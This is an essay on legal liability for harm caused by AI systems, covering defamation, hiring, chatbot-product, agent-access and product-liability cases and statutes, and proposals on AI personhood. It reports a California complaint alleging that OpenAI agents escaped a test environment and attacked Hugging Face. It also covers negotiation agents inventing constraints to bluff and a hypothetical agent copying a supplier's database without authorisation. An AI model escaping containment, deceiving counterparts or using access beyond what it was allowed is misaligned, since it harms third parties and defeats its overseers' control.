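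In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, since ChatGPT had shown him warnings about its limits and he had reason to doubt the output. Walters also had to show fault. He argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system that it knew would sometimes produce false statements. The judge thought that accepting this argument would impose liability without fault, and that OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no loss.

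In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the judge based each step of the reasoning on what OpenAI had done or how a human reader would take the words, so the case does not support the idea that a chatbot is legally responsible for what it says. The claim failed for lack of fault and harm, and might well have gone differently if Riehl had published the story.

The contrast with Hamburg is partly due to the different remedies the claimants sought. Campact wanted an order to stop xAI from repeating a false statement, which German law allows without proof of fault, whereas Walters wanted damages. A company can also rely on its warnings more easily when one sceptical journalist reads an answer in private than when its chatbot posts the answer to a public account.

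### When software turns down a job application

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them turned him down. He is Black and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He alleges that the software screens out people like him, and cites one rejection that arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its products discriminate.

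Mobley sued Workday, not the employers. American discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and the agents of employers, and a software supplier is not obviously any of these. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco held that Workday was not an employment agency but could be the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday the job of deciding which candidates to reject, which their own staff used to do. Lin wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers could "gut" the discrimination laws.

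The "agent" here is the company Workday, which can pay damages, not its software. Lin distinguished Workday from a supplier of spreadsheets or email, which an employer might also use to sort applicants. She looked at what Workday's software was alleged to do, whereas the US patent office calls every AI system a tool. On her reasoning, the case against a supplier gets stronger as its software takes over more of the decision.

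In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. She did not find in either order that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Both orders rest on allegations that she had to take as true or needed only to find plausible.

*Mobley* also makes it harder for an employer and its software supplier to avoid liability by blaming each other. The employer can say that it only followed the software's recommendation, and the supplier can say that it only sold software. If the supplier is the employer's agent, a court can hold both liable.

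### A chatbot as a product

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. She sued Character Technologies, whose app let people talk with AI characters, alleging that the app's design had made him dependent on a chatbot and that the company had failed to protect children. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which she accused of helping to build the technology.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the defendants asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed.

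On a product claim, Garcia would not have had to show that anyone intended or foresaw a particular conversation. However, the line between design and ideas would have been hard to draw at trial, because a chatbot's design largely consists of the kinds of things it tends to say. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court will draw that line in this case, and Conway's order remains a preliminary ruling on unproven allegations.

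### Permission from the user

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an agent that acts for its user against the wishes of a third party, whereas the cases so far involved complaints about systems that defendants had made available to the public. Perplexity's browser, Comet, can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there on the customer's instructions. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued it in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access, alleging that Comet disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity answered that an assistant working for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

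In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Based on early evidence, she thought Amazon was likely to prove that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit then put the injunction on hold while Perplexity appealed.

The Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that a company could not keep using Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. Similarly, a gym member who lends a courier her locker key does not give him the right to enter if the gym has barred him. This reasoning weighs against Perplexity, though its argument has some appeal, since a shopper who may click a button herself can surely ask someone else to click it.

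Chesney did not need to decide whether Comet had any legal standing, because Amazon claimed that Perplexity had gained access through Comet. The harder case would be an agent that a user runs on her own computer with free software, since the developer might have no part in the visit. The user would be the obvious defendant, though she might not know that the agent had gone to Amazon.

### Laws against blaming the machine

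A California statute now bars the argument attributed to Air Canada. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The statute does not make any of them liable. The claimant still has to prove the ordinary elements of the case, and the statute expressly lets defendants dispute causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the fault. So a company can't argue that "the AI did it", but it can argue that it could not have foreseen what the AI would do. In many cases the two arguments will use the same evidence, but the second puts the company's own conduct at issue, including what it tested and what it ignored.

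The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defect. When courts judge whether a system is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

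The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, the court may presume one, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. Manufacturers keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes it. Developers of learning systems will probably try to use that defence, although a tendency to behave unexpectedly is not undiscoverable if it is already known.

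The harms it covers are limited to death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It would not have covered Moffatt's claim over his fare, Campact's over its reputation or Mobley's over his job applications. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, was meant to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Fault-based claims therefore remain under national laws, which differ.

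Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how a car drives before the car may drive itself on British roads. The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while the system is engaged, but must still insure it and take over when properly prompted. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

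A human driver has a duty to drive safely and can be criminally liable for a particular piece of bad driving. Under the scheme, the company takes on the duty, but nobody takes on the driver's criminal liability. Parliament could arrange this because a car has a known maker and a narrow task. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027, so no court has yet tested it.

Some American states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Each law also denies it to other things, such as animals or the natural environment. No AI system had been close to getting legal personhood, although some scholars have proposed a limited form. In practice, the laws prevent a company from shifting its liabilities to a machine that owns nothing. They rule out the AI system as a defendant, but who is liable instead depends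 on other law.

### California and the escaped agents

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court over a July incident in which the company's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not released the agents to the public, and nobody outside the company had asked them to do anything.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "based on information and belief", the usual wording for claims a party has yet to prove. It alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It also alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while training and testing them, and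 that it had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

In its complaint, the state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the events "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and says they were "entirely foreseeable", because the company chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and without proper oversight. This argument attributes the attack to OpenAI through the company's own decisions, so the state does not need to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face attacked, or to address what the agents wanted.

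This theory is compatible with the state's allegation that the models "do not behave predictably", because a kind of harm can be foreseeable even when the particular act is not. Someone who sets off a box of fireworks in a dry field can foresee a fire without knowing where each firework will land. On the state's account, OpenAI needed to know only that its agents might attack somebody, not that they would choose Hugging Face. The models' unpredictability then counts against the company, as a reason for stronger containment and closer monitoring.

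The strength of the state's case depends on what staff knew in those weeks before the attack. It is strong if they carried on after seeing agents leave the test environment, but much weaker if the warning signs were visible only in hindsight, among a vast number of logs. The court has not yet heard evidence on this.

Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state is relying on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers dangers to the community at large, rather than on the claims typical of an ordinary accident case. It wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost because of them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI assured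 the public that it tested its models in secure conditions under constant oversight. The state could win on that claim even if nobody was at fault for the attack.

Foreseeability may not be enough for the nuisance claim. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers had actually known of the hazard they were helping to create. This may be one reason the complaint repeatedly alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous.

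OpenAI first responded through a press statement, in which its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' misaligned activity, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The company cited its technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, its notices to the affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. It also said the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab".

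Most of this concerns what OpenAI did after July, which is relevant to whether the court needs to order anything now but is little evidence of whether the company was careful before. The remark about other laboratories could help either side. If they all take similar precautions and all have similar escapes, OpenAI can argue that it met the industry standard, although courts sometimes find a whole industry careless. But if every laboratory has identified the problem, it is hard to argue that OpenAI could not have foreseen it.

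OpenAI did not say in its statement that the agents were responsible for their own actions. AB 316 would bar the company from using that defence where the statute applies, and OpenAI would gain little from it elsewhere. The remaining questions for the court are what OpenAI's staff knew about the models, what they told the public, and what they did to contain the agents.

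## What the rulings on credit imply for responsibility

The DABUS rulings don't settle who is to blame when an AI system causes harm. An AI system that can't be an inventor isn't necessarily a tool, and even if it is one, the person using it answers for everything it does only in some cases.

### From "not an inventor" to "the user is liable"

The first step treats rulings about what a word means as if they described what AI systems are. The courts that refused Thaler's patent applications interpreted words such as "individual" and "deviser" in patent statutes. A company can't be an inventor under those statutes either, but that doesn't make it a tool. Most of the judges also assumed that DABUS had worked alone when they ruled against Thaler, so their rulings aren't evidence that AI systems lack initiative. The US patent office does call AI systems tools, but it means only that they cannot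 be joint inventors.

The second step is wrong about tools. If the head flies off a new hammer and breaks a neighbour's window, the man swinging it is liable only if he was careless, and the manufacturer may have to pay instead. A claimant always needs a legal ground, and the right defendant may be the developer or the deployer. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law under which courts divide the fault for some discriminatory automated decisions between developers and deployers, according to how much each was to blame.

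One part of the patent rulings does apply to responsibility. The law doesn't recognise a machine as a person, so a machine can't own or assign an invention, and it can't owe a duty of care or pay damages either. This rules out the machine as a defendant but leaves open who the defendant should be.

Ordinary people don't automatically pick the user or the company either. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping in which fraudsters used a cloned voice. The participants first divided the fault between the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and 36 percent blamed the system itself. They then learned that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Between 27 and 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the system,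 depending on how the shift is calculated, moved some of that blame to the victim or the user.

This matters because fault reduces compensation. A victim who loses $100,000 and is 1 percent at fault gets $99,000 under comparative negligence, but nothing under the harsher rule of contributory negligence. Real jurors hear evidence and deliberate together, and the range is too wide to tell us much about the size of the effect. But the experiment does suggest that a law that only rules out blaming the machine could leave some victims worse off. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect their full compensation from anyone who deployed or used the system carelessly.

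### Credit can lapse, but a loss cannot

If no human contributed enough to an invention or a picture, a court can refuse the patent or copyright and leave the work to the public. Ryan Abbott, in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), reports that the engineering company Siemens could not apply to protect several AI-generated inventions because it could not find a human who qualified as the inventor. Siemens still had the inventions without the chance of a monopoly on them.

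A loss doesn't lapse in this way, so judges in a liability case always choose between leaving it with whoever suffered it and shifting it to someone else.

Sometimes nobody may be liable for harm an AI system causes. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, imagines a household robot that injures a baby while cleaning. The robot was designed to recognise people and avoid hurting them, and had passed an enormous number of tests. Nobody knows whether it mistook the baby for rubbish or worked out that the home would be cleaner without him. A court could well find that the harm was foreseeable, since a robot that moves around a home might hurt a child for some reason. But the makers would not have been negligent if they had taken all reasonable precautions.

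The Law Commission points out that the law already leaves some human-caused harm uncompensated. A gap in liability is a problem only if it defeats the purposes of liability. Product liability might still help the family in this example, because a cleaning robot that injures a baby looks defective however carefully its makers tested it.

Moral philosophers have described a similar asymmetry. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue that carelessness can be enough for blame, while credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay deserves little praise for its good paragraphs but can fairly be blamed for its invented quotations. The legal tests differ in that effort alone doesn't earn copyright. The moral argument makes it less surprising that people can be blamed for work they get no credit for, but it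 doesn't justify the particular tests that courts use.

In practice, applicants lose credit for an AI-generated invention only if somebody asks how it came about. Abbott thinks patent offices have probably granted patents on such inventions for decades, because applicants did not mention the AI. Usually only a competitor has much reason to ask, whereas an injured person has an obvious reason to find out what caused the injury.

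### Losing on both sides

The reverse worry is that a person could be refused credit for an output and still be held liable for it. Suppose a baker asks an image generator for a poster of a fox carrying a loaf. The US Copyright Office refuses to register the picture because the system, not the baker, determined what the fox looks like. An illustrator then sues him because the fox is nearly identical to one of hers that the system was trained on. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, note that infringing copyright in the United States does not require an intention to infringe, so the baker could be liable for the picture even though he didn't control it enough to hold the copyright.

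The baker has a reasonable complaint. When he claims the picture of the fox, officials tell him that the machine made the important choices, but when somebody else objects to it, a court holds him responsible. *What Makes Creation Human*, a 2026 paper on authorship and human control, calls this "losing on both sides" and argues that an author should be a person who can defend the work, respond to challenges and correct it. One could add that whoever carries the risk of an activity should normally get the rewards, which would suggest that the baker should own the picture if he has to answer for it.

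The best reply is that the two decisions concern different acts. The baker did not draw the fox, but he printed it and hung it in his window. A newspaper that publishes a reader's letter does not become its author, yet it can be liable if the letter is defamatory, and few people find that contradictory. The stakes also differ, because copyright would let the baker stop everyone else from copying the fox for decades, while the illustrator wants only to protect her own drawing. The baker also got some benefit from the fox, since he had a poster without paying an illustrator.

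This reply seems right, but it limits what a court may say. A judge can hold the baker liable because he published the picture, or because he failed to check it when he should have. But if he lost his copyright claim because he didn't control the details of the fox, she can't consistently say that he did control them. The complaint would be stronger if he had kept the picture on his own computer and the illustrator sued him only for generating it.

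The two Munich rulings treat users consistently. One held that the man whose prompts produced the logos was not their author, and the other held that the users whose prompts produced the song lyrics had not reproduced them. On that approach, a user who contributes little gets neither credit nor blame for producing the output, but could still be liable for how they use it afterwards.

### Where the tests match and where they don't

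Conception, like intent and knowledge, concerns what somebody had in mind. Someone who commits perjury, for example, must know or believe that his statement is false. If nobody conceived an invention, it has no inventor, but the law can often hold someone liable even when nobody had the relevant thought. Contract law judges people's intentions by what a reasonable observer would have understood, and criminal law sometimes requires only recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk.

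*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that releasing a powerful and unpredictable system into a high-risk field without adequate safeguards may be reckless, even if nobody foresaw the particular harm. A chemist may therefore be to blame for harm if she knew that her system would probably do something dangerous, but she has not conceived a new glue just because she knew the system would probably find one.

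Some crimes still require a guilty state of mind, and when an AI system does the act, there may be no person who had one. The Law Commission imagines an AI system that writes all of a company's messages to investors and learns that false statements persuade more investors to sign. No employee reads the messages. Under British financial law, the company commits an offence only if it knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were, and a prosecutor might not be able to prove either.

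The German test for inventors, which asks whether someone significantly influenced the invention, is closer to strict liability, under which a defendant can be liable without having been careless. Neither test depends on anybody's state of mind, but they tend to pick out different people. Product liability extends to the manufacturer, partly because manufacturers are well placed to make products safer and to insure against accidents. A test for inventors has to stop before it reaches the manufacturer. Product liability also requires a defect, so a manufacturer may owe nothing if a system that works properly hurts somebody. Patent law has no equivalent requirement.

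An artist who gives a machine control over the details of a picture weakens his copyright claim, but a warehouse manager who leaves a robot forklift unsupervised may strengthen the negligence case against her. Ayres and Balkin compare her to an employer who fails to train or supervise staff properly. California makes this kind of accusation against OpenAI, saying the company lost control of its agents.

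Another difference is that an artist needs control over what the picture looks like, while the manager needs control over the danger. She can let the forklift choose its own route as long as she keeps people out of the aisle. A finding that someone lacked creative control is therefore little evidence of whether she took reasonable care.

### Treating machines like people, or like risks

Abbott, who argued part of Thaler's case in the English courts, wants AI systems to be recognised as inventors but does not want them to be defendants. His principle of AI legal neutrality is that "the law should not discriminate between AI and human behavior". In patent law, this means recognising an AI system as the inventor when it does what a human inventor would have had to do. In accident law, it means judging the machine's conduct by the standard of a reasonable person and making the manufacturer pay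 if the conduct falls short. He expressly does not advocate rights or legal personhood for AI systems, which have no money and are not deterred by lawsuits.

Suppose a self-driving car hits a child who runs in front of it. Under Abbott's approach, the manufacturer pays only if a careful human driver would have stopped in time. He prefers this to ordinary product liability because extra liability makes the cars more expensive, so people keep driving themselves even where the machines are safer. Once the machines are much safer, he would hold human drivers to the machines' standard.

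Under Abbott's test, a manufacturer is not liable if its self-driving car brakes as fast as a careful driver would, even if a cheap software change would have made it brake faster and saved a child. Product liability law could treat the missing change as a defect, which seems the better result for the child. Abbott could reply that a stricter rule might keep more dangerous human drivers on the road, and whether he is right depends on how much the rule would raise the price of self-driving cars.

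Ayres and Balkin argue that because AI systems have no intentions, a law that requires a guilty mind could let the people who use them escape liability. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold the people who design, maintain and use it to objective standards such as reasonable care. They argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with a machine. In their view, courts consider what a person actually knew mainly to protect human freedom, which a program doesn't have.

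Ayres and Balkin's argument is weaker for defamation, because fear of liability can still affect the people behind a program. American law makes it hard for politicians to sue for defamation so that fear of making a mistake doesn't silence critics. If a chatbot's developer could be liable for any carelessness, it might stop the chatbot from discussing politicians at all, and voters would lose a source of information. Ayres and Balkin answer that courts do not protect a deliberate lie about a politician merely because listeners might want to hear it. That is true, but a chatbot's accidental error is not much like a deliberate lie. Their argument is stronger for physical injury, where nobody's freedom of speech is involved.

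### Borrowing from the law of agents

A company can be bound by things its human agent does that it neither wanted nor foresaw. Gervais and Nay would apply the same principle to AI systems, and they think more autonomy usually strengthens the case for holding the company responsible. A company that tells an agent to get the best deal has chosen to leave the details open.

One study tested how much an AI agent might add to its instructions. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, one agent was told to keep the cost down and the other to raise revenue. The agents made up budget limits and cost constraints. The setting was artificial, but a company that reads about such results will find it harder to claim it could not have expected its agent to bluff.

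The argument works well for contracts, because American statutes already recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review. It works less well for accidents and other wrongs, because vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer and, on the orthodox view, a machine can't be one. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, a 2025 analysis based on American agency law, explains that a principal may be liable even when the agent departs from its instructions. But it also explains that an agency relationship requires the agent's consent, and it's hard to see how software could consent in the legal sense.

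*Governing AI Agents* (2025) avoids this problem by using agency law only as a model for new rules. It suggests that those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents could be liable in comparable circumstances. A specialised agent, such as one for tax advice, might have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant doing the same work. This approach is easier to defend than applying the old rules directly, but a legislature or court would have to adopt it.

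### Electronic persons

The European Parliament suggested a more radical answer in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. A group of experts objected in an open letter that legal personality for robots was inappropriate. According to the Law Commission, no further steps followed.

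Opponents of making AI systems legal persons worry mainly that people would use them to avoid liability. The International Tin Council, through which governments intervened in the tin market, is a precedent. When it ran out of money in the 1980s, its creditors sued the member states in the English courts and lost, because the Council was a separate legal person responsible for its own debts. A company could similarly give a risky job to an electronic person that has almost no money. Courts can sometimes hold a legal person's owners liable, but they rarely do.

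The Law Commission nevertheless raised legal personality again in 2025 as an option that lawmakers might one day need. Personality could fill gaps in liability and might encourage innovation by separating developers from some of the risk, but the Commission recognised that it could also become a "liability shield". Lawmakers would have to decide which systems qualify, who owns them, and whether to judge negligence by the standard of a reasonable human or a reasonable machine. The Commission thought it unclear whether any existing system was advanced enough. American judges have shown little enthusiasm for the idea, according to a 2021 survey of court decisions cited in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025).

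*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) defends a limited form of personhood. It proposes an "A-corp", a company that humans own but AI systems run. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Every action would need a digital certificate identifying the A-corp, so a victim could trace the action to the owners. The owners might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

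They think making only humans liable won't be enough, because people can't watch everything their agents do. AI systems need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. If the A-corp had to pay damages, the systems running it would have less of both, so they would have a reason to be careful. This is plausible for systems that run a business for years, but much less so for one that expects to finish its task tomorrow or whose A-corp has nothing to lose. The plan would therefore need compulsory insurance or minimum capital to protect victims properly.

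The case for personhood is stronger if there is no human to sue. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship. Under maritime law, a claimant can sue the ship itself, and a court can seize it and sell it if the owners don't appear. They suggest that a court could similarly take an AI agent's money or seize its software, without anyone having to decide whether the agent is conscious or give it a vote. Seizing a ship works because the ship is valuable and can only be in one place. An agent could have copies elsewhere, so a court would probably do better to take its money.

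Others would rather make sure that a human is always responsible. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but each acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned and replaced under the law. An AI agent may have no such officeholder. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that would refuse any agent without a clear owner, and credentials that expire if an agent loses contact with its owner. These measures would help only where banks, websites and other services check the credentials.

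*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. If that worked, it would prevent some of the harm that the other proposals only assign liability for, but someone would still have to pay for the harm when the design failed.

### One coating, three questions

Suppose an engineer at a company that makes baking tins tells an AI agent to find a cheaper non-stick coating that survives 250 degrees, and goes home. Overnight the agent designs a new coating, lists every ingredient with instructions for applying it, and writes a 30-page report. Without being told to, it also uses the company's account with a supplier to copy the supplier's entire online database. When the company opened the account, it promised not to copy the database by automated means.

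In the United States, the coating probably has no inventor. The engineer had a goal and a temperature in mind, not a coating, and testing the agent's recipe the next day wouldn't change that. The patent office might well accept her as the inventor, but the patent would be open to challenge. In Germany she has a better chance of being the inventor, because starting the search or choosing the result might be enough.

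The report probably has no author in either country, because the engineer made almost none of the creative choices in it. If she rewrites the summary, she can be the author of what she adds. The company can still keep the report secret, but without copyright it will find it harder to stop copying once the report is public.

The company is the obvious defendant in both countries. In the United States, a party that breaks a contract is generally liable whether or not it was careless, so the supplier doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company knew about the copying. Gervais and Nay note that courts tend to treat an AI system as the means by which a party performs or fails to perform its duties. In California, AB 316 would also stop the company from arguing in its defense that the agent acted autonomously. A criminal case would be much harder, because the federal computer crime statute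 punishes intentional access and nobody intended the access.

Under Germany's Civil Code, a party that breaches a contractual duty owes damages unless it shows that it was not responsible for the breach. The company could argue that none of its staff were careless. The supplier would answer that the company was careless to give the agent overnight access to the account without telling it the terms. A German company is also liable for the fault of people it uses to perform its contracts, but that rule does not obviously cover software, which can't be at fault. The EU's new product liability rules wouldn't help the supplier, because nobody was injured and no property was damaged.

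| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor of the coating | Probably nobody | Possibly the engineer |
| Author of the report | Nobody, except for what the engineer adds | Nobody, except for what the engineer adds |
| Defendant | The company, generally without proof of carelessness | The company, unless it shows that it was not responsible |

The engineer made no promise to the supplier, so she is unlikely to be sued, even in Germany, where she may be the inventor. The company might try to recover its losses from the agent's developer, particularly if the developer knew the agent tended to ignore website terms but didn't warn its customers.

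If the engineer had stayed and steered the agent, both answers could change. If she had told the agent which resin to use and how to bond it to the metal, she would have a much better claim to be the inventor in either country. But if she had also seen the agent start to copy the database and let it continue, the German company would lose its best defence and owe damages.
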